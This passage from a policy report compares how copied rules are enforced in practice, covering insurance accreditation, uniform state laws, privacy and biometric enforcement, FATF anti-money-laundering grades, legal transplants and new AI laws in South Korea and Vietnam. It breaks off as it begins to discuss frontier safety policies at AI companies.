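Outside pressure was very effective at getting states to adopt model acts, but whether states also added staff seems to have depended on what the outsiders checked. The NAIC's reviewers asked who would do the work of solvency regulation, and insurance departments hired analysts. Congress made no such demand for annuities. These few cases suggest a pattern but don't prove it, and solvency regulation had the further advantage that an insurer's failure can't be hidden.

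New York's department built up its cybersecurity enforcement without outside review, which suggests that such review isn't essential. Tennessee's experience suggests that it isn't enough either, since the department had the powers, the staff and the certificate but failed to act on what its analysts reported. Review probably helps most where a commissioner wants to enforce a rule and needs an argument for a bigger budget. It can do much less about a department that is unwilling to act, unless reviewers look closely at how the department handled its worst cases.

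The NAIC would struggle to add the AI bulletin itself to its accreditation standards, because anyone who proposes a new standard has to explain how it relates directly to solvency, and a biased pricing model can be profitable. It could address part of the problem faster through its handbook for financial examiners, which is already incorporated into the standards and where changes can take effect without the four-year wait. If the NAIC put its AI questions there, reviewers could start asking whether a department has anyone able to use them. They would be looking for AI that might bankrupt an insurer, however, and could still miss a model that overcharges customers.

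## What do uniform state laws show about rules that courts enforce?

Every state has enacted all or part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of statutes on sales, loans, cheques and other business dealings. No state examiner checks that a furniture supplier obeys it, but businesses rely on it daily because a customer who loses money when a supplier breaks the rules can sue. The code is the best-known work of the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts laws for all the states. The Commission has had far less success with consumer privacy, where victims often don't know they have been harmed.

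### How the Commission drafts an act

The Commission has more than 300 members and pays none of them. It usually begins by appointing a study committee to find out whether states need an act on a subject and could realistically pass one. If the Commission goes ahead, it appoints a drafting committee and an expert, usually a law professor, to help. The American Bar Association sends advisers, and interested groups can send observers, who comment but don't vote. All the commissioners then debate the draft section by section at two or more annual meetings. Each state has one vote on the final text, which needs the support of at least 20 states and a majority of those present, according to the Uniform Law Commission.

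This vote binds no legislature, and some acts fail in individual states. In 2025 a uniform act on health care decisions failed in Virginia's legislature, and the governor vetoed a bill containing another on moving easements, according to Virginia's *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026). States amend other acts before passing them. Stradley Ronon, a law firm whose partner Lisa Jacobs is the Commission's president, expects Pennsylvania to pass a uniform act on debt judgments only with changes that satisfy a legal aid group in Philadelphia (*Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, 2026).

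The Commission's budget for the year to June 2026 was about $5.2 million. It planned to spend roughly 35% on studying and drafting acts, 30% on helping legislatures pass them and educating the public, and the rest on administration, governance and premises. None of these categories covers checking whether anyone obeys the acts, though for most commercial law that is not a serious gap.

### Why the commercial code needs no examiners

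Suppose a café buys 40 chairs for $6,000 and half of them collapse in the first week. Under the code's article on sales, the owner can normally claim the difference between what the chairs are worth and what they would be worth if sound. She learns of the breach when the chairs collapse, and she can prove it with the chairs, the order and the invoice. The supplier knows this, so it will often replace the chairs without a lawsuit.

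The drafters assumed that buyers would notice defects. A buyer loses her claim unless she tells the seller within a reasonable time after she discovers the defect or should have discovered it. She generally has four years from delivery to sue, even if she didn't know about the defect for most of that time. These rules would be harsh if most defects were invisible.

Other parts of the code need even less policing, because people follow them to protect themselves. A lender that takes a company's equipment as security usually files a public notice of its claim, since another creditor might otherwise get the equipment first. State offices keep these notices but don't inspect the loans. The same reasoning applies to the 2022 amendments on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, which settle who owns an asset after a transfer and which lender has the first claim on it. A briefing for Kentucky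 legislators, *UCC Amendments (2022)*, stresses that the amendments do not regulate how anyone uses such assets.

The public still pays for some enforcement through state funding for the courts. But judges were already hearing contract disputes before their states enacted the code, and the parties' lawyers gather the evidence and explain the law to them. A state that adopts the code therefore gets a rule that its existing courts can enforce. An insurance department that adopts the AI bulletin may have nobody who can do the equivalent work.

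Courts also have help interpreting the text consistently. One stated purpose of the code is to make the law uniform, so a judge in Ohio has good reason to follow a Texas decision on the same section, although it doesn't bind her. The official comments explain what the drafters meant. In 1961, the Commission and its partner, the American Law Institute, set up a Permanent Editorial Board that monitors commercial law and recommends amendments, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code*. Since 1990, the board has also published commentaries on points where judges and scholars disagree, according to *Uniform Commercial Code (UCC)* from Duke University's Goodson Law Library. Insurance commissioners have no comparable body of public decisions on the AI bulletin.

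### Where uniformity slips

States update the Uniform Commercial Code at different speeds. New York enacted the 2022 amendments in December 2025, joining 32 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025). Martinez (2025), in *New York adopts 2022 UCC amendments*, counts New York as the 33rd jurisdiction, one fewer than Morgan Lewis' total. On either count, about a third of the states were still using older text more than three years after the amendments came out. Drafters also revised individual articles at different times, and for years nobody kept a unified official version of the whole code up to date, according to the American Law Institute's *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2025).

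The second problem arises in court. According to *More in Defense of U.C.C. Methodology*, a reply to the law professor Robert Scott, he argues that the sales article is uniform on paper but not in substance. The code directs judges to consider context, such as trade customs and the parties' conduct, when they interpret a contract. Two judges can apply the same words to similar contracts and reach different results because they heard different evidence about context. Scott thinks this also leaves businesses with fewer standard terms whose meaning they can rely on.

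Some of this variation may be harmless. If timber merchants and software firms mean different things by "prompt delivery", a court that treats them differently is applying the rule properly. The variation matters when the same case would win in one state and lose in another, and counting the states that enacted a law can't show how often that happens.

### Is uniformity worth having?

States seem to be fairly selective about which uniform acts they enact. *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (Ribstein and Kobayashi, 1996) weighed the costs and benefits of uniformity across the Commission's proposals and compared the results with the acts' success in state legislatures. States tended to adopt the acts where uniformity looked efficient. But the Commission also proposed many acts where uniformity did not look efficient, and its influence got some of them adopted.

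The result is plausible, because a bank that handles cheques from every state saves money if the same rules apply to all of them, while a rule about a garden fence affects two neighbours in the same state. But states that all enact the same text can't learn from each other's experiments. Deciding where the benefits of uniformity outweigh its drawbacks involves judgement, so another researcher might sort the acts differently. The study also covers only what legislatures enact, which is the first of the four steps.

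A dispute over software shows that states can have a common rule without all passing the same law. The Commission and the American Law Institute spent years on a new article about software licences, but the institute withdrew after heavy criticism. The Commission then issued the text as a separate act, which only Virginia and Maryland enacted. Kobayashi and Ribstein (2000), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, argue that critics worried too much about particular terms and too little about competition between jurisdictions. A software company can often get a single set of rules without persuading 50 legislatures, by naming one state's law in its contracts with customers everywhere.

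In its defence, the Commission says it seeks uniformity only where this is desirable and practicable. It calls an act a "model" act when the act can achieve most of its purposes without every state adopting all of it. According to the Kentucky briefing, interstate markets developed because the commercial code gave businesses standard default rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since railways and mail-order companies built national markets decades before the code existed. Scott, in *Rethinking The Uniformity Norm In Commercial Law*, complains that in the thirty years after the states adopted the code, almost nobody examined whether uniformity had produced the expected benefits. The code is easier to defend as a set of rules that people can enforce themselves than as a source of identical wording.

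### A uniform privacy act that no state wanted

The Commission began work on consumer privacy in 2019 and approved its Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021. The act sorts uses of personal data into three groups. A company may use data without consent in ways that people would ordinarily expect or that substantially benefit them. It must give people notice of an unexpected use and let them refuse, and it needs their explicit consent if the data is sensitive, such as health records. The act bans uses likely to cause significant harm. People can see and correct their data but have no right to have it deleted.

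More than a year later, legislators had introduced the act only in the District of Columbia, Nebraska and Oklahoma, and none had adopted it, according to Georgetown Law Technology Review's *The ULC’s Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act*. In early 2026 the Commission was still offering it for enactment. By then Nebraska had passed a different privacy law, and Oklahoma did the same in March 2026. Both laws resemble the one Virginia passed in March 2021, four months before the Commission finished its act.

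The Commission's slow and careful procedure probably hurt it here. Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law* warned in 2021 that states might hesitate over an act so unlike the laws of California, Virginia and Colorado. A company that had just built its systems around Virginia's rules had little reason to lobby for new ones. Consumer groups did not want the act either. In *The Uniform Law Commission’s “Privacy Bill” Fails to Protect Privacy* (2022), Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained that it deepened the split between states and did very little to protect privacy. James McKay, a uniform law commissioner in the District of Columbia, defended the act in a letter with the local bill as offering real protection without "onerous, and often impossible, burdens" on companies (McKay 2021).

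Enforcement was also disputed. In the *Coalition Letter to the Uniform Law Commission* (2021), from the estate agents' trade association NAR, over forty business organisations warned that the draft's enforcement provisions would discourage uniform adoption. The official text, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* (2021), leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, under each state's existing consumer protection law. (The Georgetown article wrongly says that the act has no mechanism for government enforcement.) A clause barring private suits appears in brackets, meaning that states can include it or leave it out. This left legislatures to decide who could sue, the question companies and consumer groups cared about most.

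### The template that spread instead

Virginia's privacy law became a template without a central body to maintain it. Most state privacy laws now follow a similar model, according to Byte Back (2026), which counted 24 states with privacy laws in June 2026. In September the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted 23. The difference is probably Florida. Its law covers mainly very large companies, and some trackers leave it out, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer Privacy Remains Focus for State Legislators*. Four of the laws date from 2026 and have yet to take effect. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's begin in January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). So 19 or 20 states have a law in force now.

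Under nearly all state comprehensive privacy laws, only the state can enforce the law, usually through its attorney general. California lets people sue over data breaches, but no state lets them sue over violations in general. Most states also give a company 30 to 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the attorney general can start a formal action, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States*. A company that expects a warning has less reason to comply before one arrives, though the grace period may be fair to a small business that made an honest mistake.

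The public record of enforcement is uneven. In California, both a dedicated privacy agency and the attorney general have penalised companies. The agency's largest settlement by early 2026 was $1.35 million from Tractor Supply, a chain of farm shops, according to Secure Privacy's *US State Privacy Law Tracker (2026)*. The attorney general fined General Motors for sharing drivers' location and driving data, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026). In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that its subsidiary collected drivers' location data through software inside other companies' phone apps. Connecticut's first settlement under its privacy law, with a ticket seller in July 2025, was for $85,000.

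Like New York in cybersecurity, California wrote its own privacy law and has specialists to enforce it. Elsewhere, privacy lawyers often work in consumer protection offices that also deal with scams, robocalls and misleading advertising. Mack's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement* describes a move towards coordinated investigations by several states, which could let a small office benefit from a larger one's expertise. To find out whether staffing limits enforcement, a researcher would need to compare the number of privacy lawyers in each office with the complaints it receives and the cases it brings.

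State privacy laws are becoming less alike. More than half of the states with comprehensive laws have amended them, most recently Delaware in September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026) reports that Maryland, Connecticut, Virginia and Oregon have banned the sale of precise location data, and that Connecticut and Maryland have also banned the use of personal data to set individual prices. Many of these changes strengthen protection, but they also give enforcement officials more to check.

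Massachusetts may become the first state to allow general private suits. In June 2026, its House voted 146–0 for a data privacy bill that would let individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate has also passed a version, but in early December the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* urges them to keep private suits, which the state's existing consumer protection law already allows. Suresh's opinion piece *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include* (2026) argues that the law can't truly protect people without them.

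### When can private suits replace examiners?

The contrast between the café's chairs and a driver's location data suggests that a copied rule needs few public examiners when injured people can detect a breach, prove it, and gain more from suing than the suit costs them. If this is right, states that allow private suits over such breaches should see cases even where public enforcers have few staff. Where people can't detect or prove a breach, or would gain little from suing, the number of cases should depend much more on how many staff public enforcers have.

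Laws on biometric data, such as scans of people's faces, offer a rough test. Illinois has allowed private suits since 2008, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so victims don't have to show that they lost money. Users sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that recognised faces in photos and suggested names, and the company later settled for $650 million. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general sue. The state brought its first case under that law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

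Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued seven years before Texas did, over a violation they could see on their own screens. The comparison suggests that enforcement by a single official can start very late, though Illinois lawyers also made little use of their law until 2015. It doesn't show that public enforcement is weak, since the Texas settlement was more than twice as large.

Lawsuits over online tracking complicate the claim, because the victim need not notice a breach if somebody else can observe it from outside and has a reason to look. Most people can't see the code that reports their visit to a website to an advertising company, but a lawyer can open the website, record what data it sends and to whom, and then look for a client. The law firm Stinson described a surge in online privacy suits in January 2026, driven partly by aggressive plaintiffs' lawyers.

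### AI harms that the victim cannot see

Unlike a tracking script, which runs in the visitor's own browser, an insurer's pricing model runs on the insurer's computers. An outsider can compare quotes for invented customers, but can't easily see what real customers paid or what risks they posed. The table applies the claim to four cases. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, and some suits won't fit them.

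| Breach | Can the victim detect it? | Can the victim prove it? | Is suing worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells chairs that collapse | Yes | Usually, with the chairs and the contract | Yes, if the loss is large enough |
| An insurer's AI wrongly refuses a claim | The refusal, but not the AI's part in it | Often, with the policy and the victim's own records | Often |
| A pricing model overcharges one group | Rarely | Only with other customers' data | Rarely alone, perhaps as a group |
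| Hiring software screens out older applicants | Only the rejections | Only with the employer's or vendor's data | Perhaps as a group |

A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim can sue without knowing that an AI model was involved. Private suits can correct some AI errors in claims this way, one customer at a time. But the customer would usually have to sue under contract law or another statute, because the NAIC drafted its model act on claims settlement so as not to create a private right to sue.

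Unfair pricing is much harder for customers to challenge. If a model overcharges 50,000 people by $60 a year, they lose $3 million a year in total, but no one would hire a lawyer over $60. A group action could make a suit worthwhile, but the customers would still lack evidence. A court will usually order an insurer to hand over its data only after the customers have described facts that make discrimination plausible, and they need the data to find those facts. A market conduct examiner can demand the data without suspecting anything. Private suits therefore can't readily replace examiners for this kind of harm, and enforcement of the laws that the AI bulletin cites will probably depend on public staff.

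Hiring is a partial counterexample. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, after he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him. One rejection came before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. A determined person can sometimes infer a hidden decision from a pattern of outcomes, but few people apply for enough jobs, or buy enough insurance, to see a pattern.

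Legislatures can make some of these breaches easier to detect. Connecticut is phasing in a law that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in workplace decisions and prevents them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026). An applicant would then know that software played a part in the decision, but would still need to know how it treated other applicants. Frontier safety policies are harder to enforce privately, because an AI company can skip a promised test without injuring anyone who could sue.

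### The Commission's work on AI

The Commission has not offered states an act on how private companies use AI. In September 2023 it announced a committee to study AI in state government, including procurement, audits, bias and ways for people to appeal, according to CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data. A memo for the committee, the Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024), grouped the states' laws and bills into procurement rules, procedural safeguards and rules for particular settings. In spring 2026 the project was still at the study stage. The Commission also had a committee studying neural data. The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* page listed a project on pornographic deepfakes as "not currently active".

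None of the four acts that the Commission approved in July 2026 concerns AI. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announces two drafting committees, one on property fraud and the other on pet custody after divorce. If the Commission started drafting an AI act now, its rules would require at least two years of work, and states would then need time to enact it. It moved at a similar pace on privacy, and Virginia enacted a privacy law before the Commission had finished its own act.

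The American Law Institute's work is more relevant to private suits. Its advisers met in June 2026 to discuss *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project on who should pay when AI causes harm. Judges can follow the institute's principles without waiting for a legislature, but they don't have to. Clearer liability rules could make some AI harms easier to prove and more worth suing over, but a customer who sees only one insurance quote would still have no reason to call a lawyer.

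## How wide is the gap between copied law and practice across countries?

Money laundering rarely leaves a victim who could sue, because the criminal and the person who moves the money both want the transfer to succeed. Governments therefore have to look for it themselves, and 205 jurisdictions have promised to do so under one template, the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* explains that each country gets two kinds of grade, one for its laws and one for how well they work in practice. The grades provide a measure of the gap between law and practice, which few other templates have.

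### Two grades for each country

Experts from several other governments visit a country and judge it by a common method. They give 40 grades for law, one for each FATF recommendation, and 11 for effect, one for each result that a working system should achieve. FATF (2022) describes both grading scales.

| Grade for law | Shortcomings | Grade for effect | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
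| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

The top two grades on each scale count as a pass. On company ownership, for example, evaluators ask whether the law lets officials find out who really owns a company, and whether criminals can still hide behind shell companies. About 52% of jurisdictions had adequate laws on this, but only 9% were effective. The pass mark for effectiveness looks more generous, since a country can pass while still needing moderate improvements. So the wording of the scales probably doesn't explain the gap.

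By December 2021, FATF and its partners had evaluated 120 jurisdictions. On average, jurisdictions received passing grades on 76% of the measures of their laws and 21% of the measures of how well those laws worked in practice. FATF's own members, which mostly have large economies, had a fairly similar pass rate to other jurisdictions for law (85% against 73%), but about three times their pass rate for practice (43% against 14%). Supervision, the area closest to an insurance examiner's work, was among the weakest, with 10% of countries effective.

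More recent figures show the same pattern. Compliance in law now exceeds 75% in every major area of FATF's work, according to NGM's *About the FATF*. The Basel Institute on Governance, a non-profit that ranks countries by money laundering risk, put average effectiveness at 28% in 2024, down from 30% in 2021. (This is higher than FATF's 21%, presumably because the institute gives some credit for a moderate grade.) Effectiveness was lowest for investigations, prosecutions and sanctions, at 20%, according to Family Wealth Report. In July 2025, AML Intelligence reported that 69% of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in pursuing terrorist financing cases (*Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns*).

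The average probably fell from 30% to 28% because the countries that evaluators first reached after 2021 scored lower. A country normally keeps its effectiveness grades until its next full evaluation, which can be a decade away, so the average changes mainly when evaluators reach new countries. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that enforcement got worse.

### Mongolia: 40 out of 40 for law

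In September 2017, Mongolia received passing grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations. Its five non-compliant grades included one for the supervision of lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses. It failed all 11 tests of effectiveness, with moderate grades for international cooperation and confiscating criminals' assets and low grades for the other nine.

Mongolia then changed its laws quickly. In FATF's (2025) ratings table, it passed on 35 recommendations by October 2019, 37 by September 2020 and all 40 by October 2023. The table still gives it nine low grades and two moderate ones for effectiveness. Someone who read only the latest row would conclude that Mongolia has almost perfect laws and hardly enforces them.

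That may be true, but the row compares laws from 2023 with practice from 2017. FATF added Mongolia to its public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in October 2019 and removed it a year later. To leave the list, a country has to complete nearly all of an agreed action plan, which usually covers practice as well as law. So Mongolia's enforcement had probably improved by 2020, though the grades can't show by how much.

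Mauritius changed its laws even faster. It went from 23 passes to 35 between April and September 2019 and reached 40 in January 2023, when its grades for effectiveness still dated from 2018. A country can pass a dozen overdue rules in a few months, but it can hardly train investigators and complete complex prosecutions in that time.

A fairer comparison uses only full evaluations, in which both sets of grades date from the same time.

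| Full evaluation | Law: passes out of 40 | Effect: passes out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2015 | 24 | 5 |
| Mongolia, 2017 | 20 | 0 |
| Mauritius, 2018 | 14 | 0 |
| Singapore, 2026 | 37 | 8 |

Australia and Mongolia had similar scores for law, yet Australia passed on five outcomes and Mongolia on none. Australia's police, prosecutors and financial regulators were already experienced and could do a good deal with incomplete laws. The Singapore figures come from Comsure's *FATF Praises Singapore AML*, which also reports that the evaluators criticised fines in a $3 billion laundering scandal as too low. Four countries are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a country's grade for law is a poor guide to its grade for effect.

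### What the ratings miss

FATF's grades for effect mostly cover the second and third of the four steps, capacity and checks. They do not measure how much money criminals launder, and nobody else measures it reliably either. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) ranks 177 jurisdictions by risk but does not estimate the amount. A country could prosecute more launderers because its police have improved or because more laundering is taking place.

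Countries also know when the evaluators are coming. In a sample of 59 countries, FATF found that nearly two-thirds had finished their assessment of laundering risks within the year before the visit, and for more than half it was their first. A country that finished so late may not have had time to act on its assessment. FATF complained that many governments take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws.

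After an evaluation, follow-up mainly rewards changes to the text of the law. Members of the Council of Europe's regional body received 193 upgrades for law and nine downgrades, according to the Council's *Progress in measures to combat money laundering, but shortcomings remain in key areas*. eucrim's *MONEYVAL* describes continuing weaknesses among the same members in investigation, prosecution and confiscation. The upgrades are real improvements, because prosecutors need a law before they can use it, but they are much easier to obtain than convictions.

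Rich countries don't always put the rules into law. Seven FATF members that together produce more than half of the world's GDP score below 50% on rules to stop lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company service providers from helping launderers, according to FATF (2025). These countries could probably afford the supervisors, but the professions may have more influence over national legislatures than FATF does.

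FATF has tried to shift attention towards practice. According to FATF (2026), its current round of evaluations puts more weight on results and gives each country a roadmap of actions and deadlines.

### Did countries that adapted foreign law do better?

The difference between Australia and Mongolia might have more to do with how each country acquired its legal system than with money laundering. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested this idea on 49 countries. They classed ten as origins, including England, France, Germany and the United States, because these had developed their formal law largely at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

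The researchers then divided the 39 into 11 receptive and 28 unreceptive countries. A country counts as receptive if it adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Japan's reformers first drafted codes based on French law, then switched to a mainly German model and left room for local custom. Australia is receptive because English settlers brought law they already knew. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It left out the rule requiring state approval of new corporations, then adopted that rule at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it.

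To measure how well legal institutions worked, Berkowitz and his colleagues used survey ratings from 1980 to 1995. Each runs from 0 to 10, and a higher number is better. They combined the five ratings into one index:

$$\text{Legality} = 0.381J + 0.578R + 0.503C + 0.347E + 0.384K$$

Here $J$ is the efficiency of the judiciary, $R$ the rule of law, $C$ the absence of corruption, $E$ safety from government expropriation, and $K$ safety from the government going back on contracts. The weights come from principal components analysis, which combines several measures into a single one that captures most of their variation. A country with the highest score on all five measures would get about 21.9.

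Unreceptive countries scored about 3.0 points lower than the origin countries, after controlling for whether their law was French and whether they belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Receptive countries were statistically indistinguishable from the origin countries. French law was associated with a score about 2.1 points lower. By these estimates, an unreceptive country that copied English law scored lower than a receptive one that copied French law.

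The groups' written laws differed much less. The researchers found no significant difference between origins and transplants in 19 of 22 comparisons of statutory protections for shareholders and creditors. Written law had thus converged across several continents, although the comparisons covered only investors' rights.

Countries with weaker legality tend to have lower incomes. Berkowitz and colleagues calculated that Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if the country had been receptive to the law it copied. They expected any such gain to come slowly, through better institutions.

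### Doubts about the transplant effect

The $3,785 figure for Colombia depends on the assumption that better legal institutions make a country richer, but a richer country can also pay for better courts. The researchers could not separate the two effects, so the figure is best read as an illustration of their model.

Settlers in Australia and Canada brought familiarity with English law, but they also brought capital, schooling and political connections, any of which could have produced good courts. The researchers mention rival work by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who trace today's institutions to how many early settlers survived in each colony. Studying only countries that copied laws voluntarily would test adaptation more cleanly, but it would leave few countries to compare.

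OECD membership is also an awkward control. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members by the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the statistics depend on a few unusual cases. The researchers also suggest that bad transplantation may have kept some countries out of the OECD. If so, controlling for membership hides part of the effect.

Classifying the countries involved judgement, but those with unreceptive transplants still scored lower when Berkowitz and his colleagues moved the United States, Finland and Norway from the origins to the receptive group and treated Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive. The gap also appeared in a different set of ratings from 1997–98, where it was somewhat larger relative to the spread of scores. The correlation is therefore fairly solid, but the claim that adaptation causes better enforcement is only plausible.

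### Mock compliance in East Asia

One country can enforce some copied rules and ignore others, and adaptation in the nineteenth century can't explain why. Andrew Walter, a political economist, studied this variation in *Governing Finance* (2008), which covers Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Western governments and the International Monetary Fund urged these countries to adopt international standards for bank supervision, accounting and corporate governance. Often a government adopted a standard while banks, companies or regulators carried on much as before, which Walter called "mock compliance".

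His explanation depends on who bears the cost of compliance and who can check it. Governments that needed foreign capital could not easily refuse the standards, but strict enforcement would have hurt powerful domestic firms. For example, a rule might require banks to classify a loan as bad once the borrower is unlikely to repay it. A supervisor who applied this strictly during the crisis might have had to declare half the banking system insolvent. Governments were therefore tempted to adopt the rule and let banks interpret it generously, especially since foreign investors couldn't inspect individual loans. Compliance was better with standards for publishing economic statistics, which cost companies little and which anyone could check.

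Mock compliance could become real compliance when these conditions changed. Once governments put new capital into the banks and growth returned, classifying loans honestly threatened fewer of them. South Korea also set up a unified financial supervisor and moved towards stricter loan classification, and its bank supervision became considerably more substantial. Corporate governance changed more slowly in the region, partly because the families that controlled large companies still stood to lose from it.

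Walter's account puts less weight than isomorphic mimicry does on the wish to look like a proper institution. He argues that governments knew what enforcement would involve and whom it would hurt. If he is right, training more supervisors would have helped little while the banks were too weak to survive an honest inspection.

### Data protection laws without a regulator

Data protection laws have spread almost as widely as the rules on money laundering. Graham Greenleaf, a law professor, counted 172 countries with one in *Global Data Privacy Laws 2025*. Many follow either the EU's 1995 directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018. Both call for an independent authority that can investigate companies.

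There appears to be no reliable count of how many of the 172 countries have an authority with enough staff and money to do this. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data protection authorities, has more than 130 members, but some are regional, and membership is not a measure of their budgets. Unlike FATF, the Assembly does not grade countries on whether their laws work.

The gap varies widely between countries. Lesotho passed a data protection law in 2011 and still had no commission more than a decade later. South Africa passed one in 2013, but its regulator took office only in 2016 and could not enforce the main duties until July 2021. The regulator imposed its first fine in July 2023, on the country's justice department, almost ten years after the law passed. Kenya was quicker. It passed its law in November 2019, appointed a commissioner a year later, and fined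 the phone company Oppo about two years after that for posting a person's photo without consent.

The fine in Kenya's early case shows that the new office works, but the victim in that case could see the breach. We can't tell from it whether the office can find hidden violations, such as a company secretly selling customers' data.

### AI laws modelled on the EU's

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. South Korea and Vietnam have since passed laws that adapt this approach. Both did so before the EU had enforced its rules on high-risk systems, so neither legislature could have seen evidence that those rules work.

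South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loans, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with such systems or with generative AI. It bans no uses outright. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and promotes the country's AI industry. The ministry does not appear to have published how many staff it has assigned to enforcement. A separate AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff, studies and tests models but cannot fine anyone.

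The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none can come before late January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, less than the average South Korean employee earns in a year. A large AI company would hardly notice the fine, though it might care about an official finding against it.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. It sets three levels of risk, and providers classify their own systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology has the main responsibility for the law, and again there is no public figure for enforcement staff. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The law leaves the details of penalties to the government, so the timing of the first fines also depends on further rules.

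| | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 22 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Enforcing body | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Enforcement staff | No public figure | No public figure |
| Penalties begin | Late January 2027 at the earliest | Depends on government rules; existing systems have until 2027 |

It is too early to call either law mock compliance. A grace period is reasonable while companies are still working out whether the law covers them, and both governments adapted the European model to domestic priorities. Such adaptation is a good sign in Berkowitz's terms, although a government can also adapt a law by removing whatever would be expensive to enforce.

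### Why some adopters catch up

South Korea's experience with data protection suggests that an outside incentive to build a capable regulator might turn a copied law into a working one. The country had a general data protection law from 2011, but its Personal Information Protection Commission had limited powers and shared enforcement with other bodies. South Korea wanted an "adequacy" decision from the European Commission, which lets companies send personal data from the EU without extra safeguards. Before granting one, the European Commission must consider whether the country has an independent regulator that can enforce the law, as well as what the law says. South Korea made its commission a stronger, independent authority in August 2020 and received the decision in December 2021. In August 2025 the authority fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 135 billion won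 over a data breach, which is about 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

Besides the pressure from Europe, there was plenty of demand within South Korea for a stronger regulator after people learned in 2014 of a credit card data leak that affected around 20 million people. But the outside review mattered because it covered the regulator as well as the statute, much as American solvency reviewers asked who would do the work.

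The grey list creates a similar incentive in anti-money-laundering work because a listed country can lose foreign investment. FATF can place a country under review for low grades on six or more of the 11 outcomes, even if its laws are good. By 2022 it had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. Prickett (2026) reports four more removals, those of Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the DRC. Leaving the list is better evidence of practice than passing a law, but a government may relax once the monitoring stops. A second full evaluation is a stronger test, and for countries such as Mongolia it will give the first new grades for effectiveness in about a decade.

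This kind of pressure works less well when enforcement would ruin powerful firms. South Korea's bank supervisors could be stricter once the banks had new capital, and its mobile operators could afford both better security and large fines. Most companies can probably comply with the AI Basic Act at modest cost, so real enforcement should be easier than it was for banks in 1998. But no foreign body with leverage over South Korea is checking whether the ministry has hired inspectors, and few people can tell when a company has wrongly classed its own system as low-impact.

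## How did frontier safety policies spread between AI companies, and how alike are they?

The companies that build the most capable AI models classify their own systems under frontier safety policies. Several companies wrote their policies before any law required one, and the policies now have many of the same parts.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published the first frontier safety policy on 19 September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, came up with the general idea and set it out for the whole industry the same month. Under such a policy, a company promises that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, the company will put stricter safeguards in place before going further.

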